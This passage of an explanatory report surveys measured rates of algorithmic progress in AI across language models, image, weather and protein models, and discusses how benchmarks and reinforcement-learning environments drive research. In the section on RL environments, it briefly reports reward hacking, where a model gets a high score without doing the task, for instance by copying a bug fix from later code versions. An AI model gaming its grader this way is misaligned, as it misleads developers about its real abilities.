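Splitting those 122 models by training compute changes the estimate much more. The coefficients imply a 1.7-fold shared gain for the smaller half and about a 50-fold gain for the larger half. New methods may help big models more. But the compute figures for many big commercial models are guesses by outsiders, and random errors in them would make compute look less useful than it is, which would inflate the estimated gain.

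#### Differences between and within developers

The gaps between developers were larger than the gain over time. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Mertens and colleagues call this "secret sauce", which includes better training data and the use of larger models as teachers, as well as better algorithms. The compute figures don't include the compute used to train the teachers.

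Models from the same developer also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. Even after accounting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5. Some of this variation probably reflects specialisation, since a developer can train one model mainly for mathematics and another for conversation.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half remains unexplained. The developer explains 14% to 34%, depending on which models are included. The 770 models whose base model was traced are variants of only 211 base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

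#### What moved the best scores

Compute matters far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Their headline finding that scale explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from these estimates.

The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% between those two models, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The individual-model term subtracted 1.3, meaning that GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size.

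The training compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is a website's estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. If the true number were a tenth as large, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, which would still be the largest contribution, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates, ending with DeepSeek V3, and compute still added about twice as much as shared progress.

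Better methods play a bigger role in the Rosetta Stone estimates. These imply that capability would rise by about 0.3 a year with compute held fixed, a little over half of the 0.55 a year by which the best models improved. Part of the difference is probably due to the inclusion of reasoning models, which accounted for all the frontier advances in the Rosetta Stone dataset after October 2024. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their own dataset, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

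For models below the frontier, they found that the compute needed fell much faster. Google's Flan-UL2 used 10^23.1 FLOP to reach an adjusted MMLU-Pro score of 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. When small developers are included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. Models had passed this score by January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so compute fell roughly 6-fold a year without small developers and 60-fold a year with them. Yet the regression on the same data gives a shared gain of about 3.5-fold a year.

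### Signs of faster progress in 2026

Nearly all the data behind these estimates stop in 2025. More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published the text-prediction loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

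More compute also lowers the loss, so this change is not a sevenfold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. We can't tell from the loss figures alone how much of the change came from better methods. If a good part of it came from them, the older estimates are too low for 2026.

### Comparing the rates

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress by a factor of about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a factor of about 4 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of using models instead of the cost of training them and, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition, finds an efficiency gain of a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an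 interval for that estimate. Prices themselves, which don't measure training compute, have fallen faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023 according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*.

Each rate in the table is the factor by which the compute needed falls in a year. The row from *The Price of Progress* is for the compute needed to run a model. The figures for the forecasting paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker come from Epoch AI.

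| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, largest suggested correction | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 1.13 | none |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Efficiency of running models | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
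| Mertens and colleagues | Shared gain, MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | none |
| Amodei | Personal guess | 4 | none |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared gain, MATH Level 5 | 4.4 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, median and weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 and 57 | his own guess: 20, 2 to 200 (80%) |

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led both studies under his name, reviewed most of this evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess, counting all training including post-training, was that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He didn't claim much precision. A rate of 10 a year would mean a million-fold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he found it hard to believe that the differences in their designs alone could account for that.

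The estimates differ partly because they account for post-training differently. The text-prediction estimate leaves it out, and the newer ones capture only some of its effects. Post-training can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has a good estimate of how fast it is improving.

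The estimates also depend on which models they include. Catch-up estimates follow whichever model needed the least compute, so distillation, unusually efficient developers and underestimates of a model's compute all affect them. A regression on all models averages over much of this. That is why the data Mertens and colleagues collected can give a 3.5-fold fall per year by one method and about a 60-fold fall by another.

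Statistical estimates are also sensitive to the assumed benefit of extra compute, as the Llama 3.1 figure shows. Historical data are little help in estimating that benefit because compute and methods improved together.

There may be no single rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model is wrong because past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. Experiments on small models support this, though they rely on a long extrapolation. If this is right, the measured rate depends on how much compute is used in the comparison. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which the same design saves 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate that covers a decade of growth in training runs could then credit new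 methods with gains that appeared only because the runs were larger. Davidson suspects that AI companies compare their methods every few months. Training runs grow much less in that time, so the companies' internal figures should be less distorted, but they haven't published the data he would need to check.

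## Is progress slower on newer kinds of model?

Most of the available measurements suggest that algorithms improve faster on newer kinds of model than they did on ImageNet, even though ImageNet had a fixed score and thousands of researchers working on it. But nearly all of these measurements come from fields that already had a good benchmark, so progress may still be slower on kinds of model without one.

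### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown made a few comparisons outside image recognition. For translation, they used WMT-14, a standard English-to-French test. Seq2Seq, a neural translation system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The transformer reached the same quality in 2017, a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 61 times less compute after three years, a halving every six months. The transformer also matched GNMT, Google's 2016 system, with nine times less compute after one year, a halving every four months.

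In Go, DeepMind released AlphaZero about a year after AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so reaching the same skill took about eight times less compute. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its player, OpenAI Five, from scratch. Two months after the original's best-known match, the new version reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute.

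Hernandez and Brown warn that the game results cover short periods and come mostly from single research groups, so they aren't directly comparable with the ImageNet results. The Dota figure, a fivefold reduction in training compute, is especially doubtful. If that rate had continued for a year, the reduction would have been about 16,000-fold. The original player trained for ten months while its developers changed the network and the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, whereas the retrained player had the final design and rules from the start. Part of the reduction therefore came from not having to work out what to build, and efficiency measurements normally leave out the compute used for that.

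Still, progress in both games could have slowed a lot without falling behind progress on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown calculated that a further threefold gain in Go and fivefold gain in Dota over five years would have been enough to keep up.

### Learning from fewer attempts

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured how many samples such systems need to reach a given score, where a sample is roughly one frame of a game or one step of a simulation. Dorner took the numbers from published training curves and fitted a trend to the record at each date.

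Progress was fastest on the newest of three benchmarks. On 57 Atari games, the practice an algorithm needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. On tasks where simulated bodies learn to walk or run, it halved every 5 to 24 months (11 on average) when the input was exact positions, and every 4 to 9 months (5 on average) when the input was only an image of the scene. The image-based tasks come from the newest benchmark, which appeared in 2018.

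However, these figures measure practice, not compute. Almost all the improvements came from methods that can learn from each sample several times, and many of them used more compute per sample, with a 32-fold increase in one extreme case. Compute needs probably fell more slowly than the need for practice, and may have risen for some methods.

A change of goal also explains some of the speed. Many developers of the image-based systems were explicitly trying to reduce the amount of practice needed, a goal earlier researchers had mostly ignored because simulated practice is easy to generate. On Atari, researchers made a 2017 method called Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient just by changing its settings. Gains like this come quickly when researchers first focus on a measure, but they probably run out soon.

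### Image generators, weather models and protein models

Pilz and colleagues noted that there was little analysis of algorithmic progress outside image recognition. For some newer kinds of model, two results with known dates give a rough rate of progress.

Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually removing noise. A standard test is to generate pictures in the ImageNet categories and compute FID, which measures how far they differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better). DiT, an influential design from December 2022, scored 2.27. *MPDiT* (March 2026) reports 2.05 with 8.8% of DiT's training compute, an 11.4-fold reduction. Over those 39 months, that amounts to halving the compute about every 11 months (39/log2(11.4)).

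A different pair of models gives a much faster rate. SiT, a January 2024 model closely related to DiT, reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million training steps. According to *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (2025), a model of almost the same size reached 5.0 after 200,000 steps with a new method, REG. Bhanded (2025), in *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion*, cites a 63-fold speedup for REG over SiT. Over 18 months, that means the number of training steps needed halved every three months. But REG trains the generator to match features from DINOv2, an image model that Meta had already trained, and the step count leaves out the compute used to train DINOv2.

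Bhanded combined REG with several other techniques and reached an FID of 3.49 with a model about a fifth of the size, in 80 GPU-hours. Bhanded also complains that developers test new techniques against increasingly outdated baselines, which exaggerates the gains. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) adds that published speed comparisons mix different designs and training recipes. When its experiments held both fixed and changed only how the model represented images, the best FID was 79 with raw pixels, 31 with a common image encoder and 21 with a newer one. Much of the apparent progress in generators may therefore come from better encoders, which developers train separately.

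#### Weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. WeatherBench 2, a shared test from 2023, compares their forecasts with the actual weather. Some models divide the globe into a fine grid (0.25°), and others use a coarse one (1.5°) with 1/36 as many points.

*Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) compares the training compute of such models in A100-days, or days on one Nvidia A100 chip. Stormer, a coarse-grid model from December 2023, took 128 A100-days to train, and its errors were 6.1% lower than those of a leading physics-based forecast. Otter, the paper's own model from June 2026, took 3 A100-days and had errors 11.5% lower. The compute needed therefore fell at least 43-fold in 30 months, or by half every 5.5 months.

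Progress was slower on the fine grid. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) matched the average skill of GenCast, a Google DeepMind model from December 2023, at a 10.3 times lower training cost. Over those 34 months, the cost halved about every 10 months on average. Two models released in between, FGN and FourCastNet 3, cost more to train than GenCast because their developers were trying to make forecasts faster to run.

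The choice of starting model makes an even bigger difference. FuXi, a fine-grid model from 2023, used only 26 A100-days of compute and was far more accurate than Stormer. Otter-XL, the larger version of Otter, did slightly better than FuXi with 10 A100-days. That is a 2.6-fold reduction in compute in about three years, or a halving every 26 months, even though Otter-XL has the advantage of a coarser grid.

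The figures for training compute are also uncertain. Diaconu and colleagues list Pangu-Weather, an early model, at 1,440 A100-days, while *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) reconstructs about 12,300 days on the older V100 chip. The difference between the chips is too small to explain the gap, but the lower figure may cover only one of Pangu-Weather's four networks. Chip time also depends on how efficiently a model uses the hardware. Diaconu and colleagues deliberately chose standard components that run efficiently on current chips, so some of Otter's reduction in chip time comes from better use of the hardware rather than fewer operations.

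#### Proteins

Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of amino-acid sequences. ProteinGym, a benchmark from 2023, tests how well they predict the effects of mutations in 217 sets of laboratory experiments. *HyPLM Technical Report* (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) describes HyPLM-Flash, a model trained by Tencent's AI research agent. Its score is statistically tied with the score of ESM-2 650M, a model from 2022. HyPLM-Flash used 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP and ESM-2 650M used 3.9 × 10^21, so the compute used for about the same score fell 1.4-fold in more than four years. At that rate, halving it would take about nine years.

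Measured from ESM C 600M, released in 2024, the compute needed fell 7.5-fold in about two years, halving every eight months. But ESM C 600M had used over five times as much compute as ESM-2 650M for about the same score, so most of this saving only reverses that increase. ESM-2's own compute is also uncertain. Its developers estimated it from chip time at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, four times the figure above, which would cut the nine-year halving time to less than two years. For a smaller ESM-2 model, *ProtModernBERT* (2026) had to reconstruct the compute because the original publications didn't report it.

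Results also differ on other protein tests. HyPLM-Flash was the best of 29 models at predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, ahead of models with many times its compute. Its training data included 1.6 million protein structures, which probably helped. But it was worse than ESM-2 650M at recognising which type of fold a protein has, so it showed no compute saving on that test.

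### The rates side by side

The table gives the age of each benchmark when the first model in the comparison came out. It also includes the rates for ImageNet and text prediction for reference.

| Kind of model | Age of benchmark at start | Span | What the rate counts | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, AlexNet level | 2 years | 2012–2019 | Operations | 16 months |
| Language models, text prediction | Up to about 20 years | 2012–2023 | Operations | 8 months |
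| Translation, Seq2Seq level | Under 1 year | 2014–2017 | Operations | 6 months |
| Translation, GNMT level | 2 years | 2016–2017 | Operations | 4 months |
| Go | No shared benchmark | 1 year | Operations | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | No shared benchmark | 2 months | Operations | 25 days |
| Atari players | 2 years | 2015–2020 | Samples | 10–18 months |
| Simulated control from positions | Benchmark came a year later | 2015–2020 | Samples | 5–24 months |
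| Simulated control from images | Under 1 year | 2018–2020 | Samples | 4–9 months |
| Image generators, from DiT | 5 years | 2022–2026 | Operations | 11 months |
| Weather, coarse grid, from Stormer | Under 1 year | 2023–2026 | Chip time | 5.5 months |
| Weather, fine grid, from GenCast | Under 1 year | 2023–2026 | Chip time | 10 months |
| Proteins, from ESM-2 650M | Benchmark came a year later | 2022–2026 | Operations | About 9 years |

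Progress has been faster on most new benchmarks than on ImageNet, with proteins the clear exception. Language models also depart from this pattern, because their compute needs fell quickly even on tests that researchers had used for years.

### How much of the difference is real?

Some of the difference in rates comes from comparing young fields with a mature one. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet cut the compute needed 4.3-fold in the first two years after AlexNet, halving it about every 11 months. The remaining tenfold saving took almost five years, or a halving every 17 months. The early rate is closer to the rates in the newer fields, though it is based on a single design.

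Short spans exaggerate speed because people tend to notice them when something has just gone well. MobileNet v1 and ShuffleNet v1, two of the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown tested, came out three months apart in 2017, and ShuffleNet needed about half the compute of MobileNet. Judged by those three months alone, progress on ImageNet was as fast as progress on Go. Similarly, both translation rates end with the transformer, one of the most important inventions in the field, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

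When a record rarely changes, even several years of data may not be enough to pin down the rate of progress. At the highest of the four Atari levels that Dorner examined, the record changed only once in three years. The estimated halving time ranges from 1.2 to 43 months, depending on how one fits the trend.

Easy targets slow the measured rate of progress in some tasks and speed it up in others. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the halving time was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at a score of 3,000. The harder target also gave a faster rate for the other four simulated bodies trained on exact positions. But the two highest Atari targets gave slower rates than the two lowest, and higher target scores also gave slower rates for a simulated running cheetah trained on images. The choice of target therefore adds a lot of noise, but it probably doesn't explain why the newer fields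 look faster overall.

A field whose budgets are growing quickly could also falsely appear to have better researchers or more good ideas than one whose budgets are flat. This would happen if scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

The most serious problem is how the cases were chosen. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks with high interest and widely acknowledged progress. Dorner chose popular tasks and thought popularity was probably correlated with sustained progress. The newer rates for image generators, weather and proteins come from papers that introduce a more efficient model. Researchers whose new model needs as much compute as the old one have little reason to publish that comparison.

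### Easy gains or better benchmarks?

New fields may really progress faster, because the easy gains are still there and many can be copied from older fields. A young field can adopt in one year what older fields took a decade to invent, though this is a one-time gain. In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) built a coarse-grid weather model from a standard image-generation network and Muon, a training method developed for language and vision models. It was competitive with GenCast and used less than a tenth of the training compute of leading models with a similar training objective. Otter and HyPLM-Flash also use Muon and components from language models.

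Hernandez and Brown suspect that the largest compute savings come before anyone can measure them, which also suggests that early progress is fast. Scaling up DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more.

The Atari record partly fits this picture. The easy gains seem to come in batches, with gaps between them. Progress slowed in 2016, then sped up sharply after researchers found a new approach in 2017. The best result for sample efficiency on all 57 games dates from 2018, and Dorner found nothing better by August 2020.

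The alternative is that researchers can measure a new field only after it has a good benchmark, and a good benchmark may itself speed up progress. Robotics is the clearest example. Dorner found three benchmarks for learning on physical robots, but other researchers had hardly used them. One had 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. The other two had fewer than ten citations each. There were too few results to calculate a rate of progress, so the comparison leaves out physical robots. If progress there was slow, leaving them out makes progress in new fields look faster than it is.

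The table is good evidence that newness alone doesn't slow progress. Translation, simulated control and weather forecasting all improved at least about as fast as image classification soon after their benchmarks appeared, though the control figures measure practice instead of compute. But the table can't show what happens without a settled benchmark, because even Go and Dota can be scored unambiguously by who wins. Both explanations could also be true.

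Protein models come closest to a test of whether progress is slower without a common target, since ESM-2 came out before ProteinGym and researchers still judge such models on many different tasks. Progress since then has been slow on ProteinGym and inconsistent elsewhere. The older ESM-1b was slightly better than ESM-2 650M at predicting which parts of a protein touch, though ESM-1b used a fifteenth of the compute. These results are what one would expect if researchers had no common target. But HyPLM-Flash tied on ProteinGym with three larger models that had used 6 to 83 times as much compute. If extra compute improves scores so little on this benchmark, the slow progress there may be due more to the benchmark than to the field.

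## How does a benchmark speed up the research aimed at it?

A benchmark speeds up research mainly by making ideas easy to compare. A researcher can try a change, check the score and keep whatever raises it. Because everyone uses the same test, people can also build on each other's results. This cycle is the benchmark feedback loop. Since 2024, it has also become part of how developers train models and how the models themselves work.

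### From a fixed test to a tuned system

The basic loop is much older than chatbots:

1. Someone publishes a fixed test, with data, a task and a scoring rule. A vague goal such as "understand pictures" becomes a number that everyone can try to raise.
2. A researcher changes one part of an existing system and runs the test again. If nothing else has changed, the difference in score shows whether the idea worked.
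3. Many people do this at the same time. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to a contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. Most ideas fail, so the number of attempts matters.
4. People copy what works. ARC Prize now pays for this directly. Partway through its 2026 contest it awarded $37,500 for the best open-source entries so far, which other teams could then study and improve.
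5. Everyone tunes their systems to the score until there is little left to gain. Some of this tuning helps only on the test itself.

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that progress is noticeably slower when a field lacks shared data, shared code or competitive challenges. Entrants to the $1 million Netflix Challenge had common data and a leaderboard, but they mostly didn't share code, so they couldn't build directly on each other's methods. Clinical researchers often can't share patient data, so they can't compare their methods on the same cases. Researchers who publish data and code without setting a task give others no specific score to improve.

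Donoho credits the past decade's progress in AI more to this way of working than to deep learning. In earlier decades, contests in recognising faces, fingerprints and voices had produced large gains with older methods. He thinks another technique could have taken AlexNet's place if it had attracted the same investment. His explanation is hard to test because machine learning also received enormous amounts of money and computing power. But some other sciences clearly lack basics such as usable shared code. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication effort in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and researchers could reproduce only 31% of the analyses.

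### When each group sets up its own comparison

A higher score is evidence for an idea only if nothing else has changed. When several teams re-tested published ideas under equal conditions, most of the claimed gains shrank or disappeared.

Metric learning is a stark case. It trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. Papers in the field often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019. They gave each the same underlying network and image processing, tuned its settings by the same procedure and ran it ten times.

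The table gives the share of searches in which the top result was correct, when the method combines the outputs of four trained networks.

| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Although the field had shared datasets, one widely cited 2017 paper ran its own method on ResNet-50 and compared it with rivals that used the weaker GoogLeNet. Many papers copied low scores for older methods from earlier papers without checking them, and some of those scores seem to come from a flawed implementation. Most researchers also chose their settings using the test scores. A common test therefore requires researchers to agree on what stays fixed when they compare methods, as well as to share a dataset.

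Language models have the same problem. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, starting from a model with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly changes that were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from inventors who had worked in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied confirmed that theirs were correct. However, the team kept the training settings fixed, so a method that needs its own settings could have looked worse than it is.

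Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to see how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance. Only two changes improved the score enough to pass a strict significance test. One of those, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, added 0.9 percentage points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of chance variation, so the exact number of successful changes isn't very reliable.

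The choice of score also affected how harmful a change appeared. One change worsened text prediction by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Checking these effects takes a fair amount of compute. Each run at 1.2 billion parameters took one eight-chip machine about 16 hours, and each run at 3 billion took two such machines about three days.

A weak baseline can account for an entire claimed gain. Inventors of new optimisers, the rules that update a model's parameters during training, had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, none of the ten alternatives they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2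 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times.

Failed claims like these probably don't inflate the measured rates of algorithmic progress much, since most of those rates compare whole models that developers actually trained. But they do waste effort, because researchers copy ideas that don't work and overlook some that do. A large company that tests everything in one codebase can avoid some of this, but a field of small groups with different setups will find it harder. The re-tests don't show how much faster progress would have been with a strict common test from the start.

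### The score becomes a reward

Researchers use benchmark scores to decide what to try next. Developers now also use scores to train models directly, through reinforcement learning. For language models, this took off in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. An environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a folder of code or a copy of a shopping website. A task is an instruction together with a grader that scores the result. For example, the instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader might run tests on the repaired program. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones.

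A model can't learn from comparing its attempts at a task if they all succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches around 70%. This kind of training therefore works best on abilities that a model already has to a small degree. It is less useful for an ability that no model shows, unless easier tasks lead up to it.

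Making these tasks has become an industry. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and one company estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Some environments are adapted from well-known benchmarks, so the same kind of problem can be used both to train models and to test them.

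The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may find the answer in later versions of the code. Making a grader that is hard to fool takes many rounds of checking, which limits how quickly companies can produce good tasks.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns the general idea into a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. By his criteria, a task is easy to verify if:

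- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better

Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes much the same argument in terms of practice. He writes that a model needs to be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025).

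Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed the first four criteria. Popular benchmarks therefore exclude most of the cases that could prove him wrong.

His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best ones. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The method doesn't have to be useful for anything else, because the goal is to solve that one problem.

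### Models that test their own work

Models can now also run the loop themselves while working on a task. A model can write tests for its own program, fix whatever fails, and repeat this for as long as someone pays for the computing.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much easy checking helps. He uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas, he thinks the time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, and he finds more than 100 times plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4. In March 2026 he estimated that the time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, though much shorter at 90% reliability.

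Checking helps because when a model makes a poor decision, a test fails and the model can try something else. Greenblatt also considers tasks that a developer can check during training but that the model can't check while it works. Models seem to do much worse on these than on tasks they can check themselves, and not much better than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, being able to test its own work helps a model more than having trained on checkable tasks.

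He tried this with two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

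These figures are one person's judgments, and he doesn't identify the projects. Software that is easy to check is often easy to build piece by piece, so ease of checking may not explain the whole gap. The gap also measures what finished models can do, not how fast the compute needed to train them is falling. Still, Greenblatt thinks models' judgment is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, especially in areas that are hard to train with rewards. This is what one would expect if the feedback loop matters.

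### What about abilities that have no benchmark?

If benchmarks speed up progress, the rate measured on a benchmark could overstate how fast AI improves at abilities that no benchmark measures. Ajeya Cotra made this argument in a 2020 forecast of when someone would train an AI model powerful enough to transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage.

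Cotra started from the 16-month halving time on ImageNet and the similar rate for mixed-integer solvers. Both were narrow problems with simple, well-defined benchmarks, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute it would take. They could reduce it only through proxies, for example by finding a better way to train image classifiers or language models that also helped with a transformative model.

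She added that a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and control of movement. This could slow overall progress. Suppose an ability has two parts that each take 100 units of compute to train. The compute needed halves every 8 months for one part and every 32 months for the other. After 32 months, the fast part needs about 6 units and the slow part 50. The total has fallen from 200 to 56, a factor of 3.6, even though the fast part has improved 16-fold. Over the next 32 months, the total falls only 2.2-fold, because the slow part makes up almost all of it.

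For these reasons Cotra assumed slower progress than on ImageNet. She also wrote that she had done very little research on the question, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate upward instead.

Hernandez and Brown suspect that the largest efficiency gains come before anyone can measure them, so they think efficiency may often improve faster before an ability first appears than afterwards. Early enough, the only way to get the ability would have been brute-force search, with an astronomical amount of computation. They suggest that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100-fold or more that the usual measurements miss.

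But a huge total saving doesn't have to mean a fast rate, since it could have built up over many decades. Such savings are also easy to find in hindsight, once an ability has arrived, but nobody can find them for abilities that are still missing. And Cotra treated breakthroughs that make the impossible feasible as separate from the steady gains she expected to be slower, so her view and theirs could both be right.

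They have a better answer to her point about proxies. Most of the techniques they credit for the ImageNet gains, such as better ways of connecting and normalising layers, aren't specific to images. Researchers can use them on problems with no benchmark, although Hernandez and Brown thought the gains might be small for some kinds of reasoning. Language models also weaken the argument about separate problems, because one model can learn many skills at once.

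Fast progress may also be a reason that a problem gets a benchmark. Grace's warning that people tend to measure the fields that are doing well applies here too. Hernandez and Brown report that she also thought good measures probably help a problem progress faster, and that people who measure progress may want to show a lot of it. Benchmark designers have little reason to choose a problem on which no progress seems possible. So even if well-measured problems do improve faster, their benchmarks explain only part of the difference.

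Later estimates of algorithmic progress in language models were much higher than the ImageNet rate, and Cotra's slower assumption helped make her forecast too late. This is evidence against the rate she chose, but it is weaker evidence about whether abilities without a benchmark improve more slowly, because the language-model estimates also come from benchmarks.

### From launch to near-saturation

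AI used to take much longer to reach human-level performance on a benchmark. Hernandez and Brown report that it took 15 years on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, and 7 years on ImageNet. It took only 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018.

Models have nearly solved some much harder tests in a similarly short time. FrontierMath Tier 4 originally had 48 very difficult mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%. In September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

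OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro much, since five of the eight problems it solved at least once in two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). A little over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and nearly 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (Buntz, 2026, *Research & Development World*).

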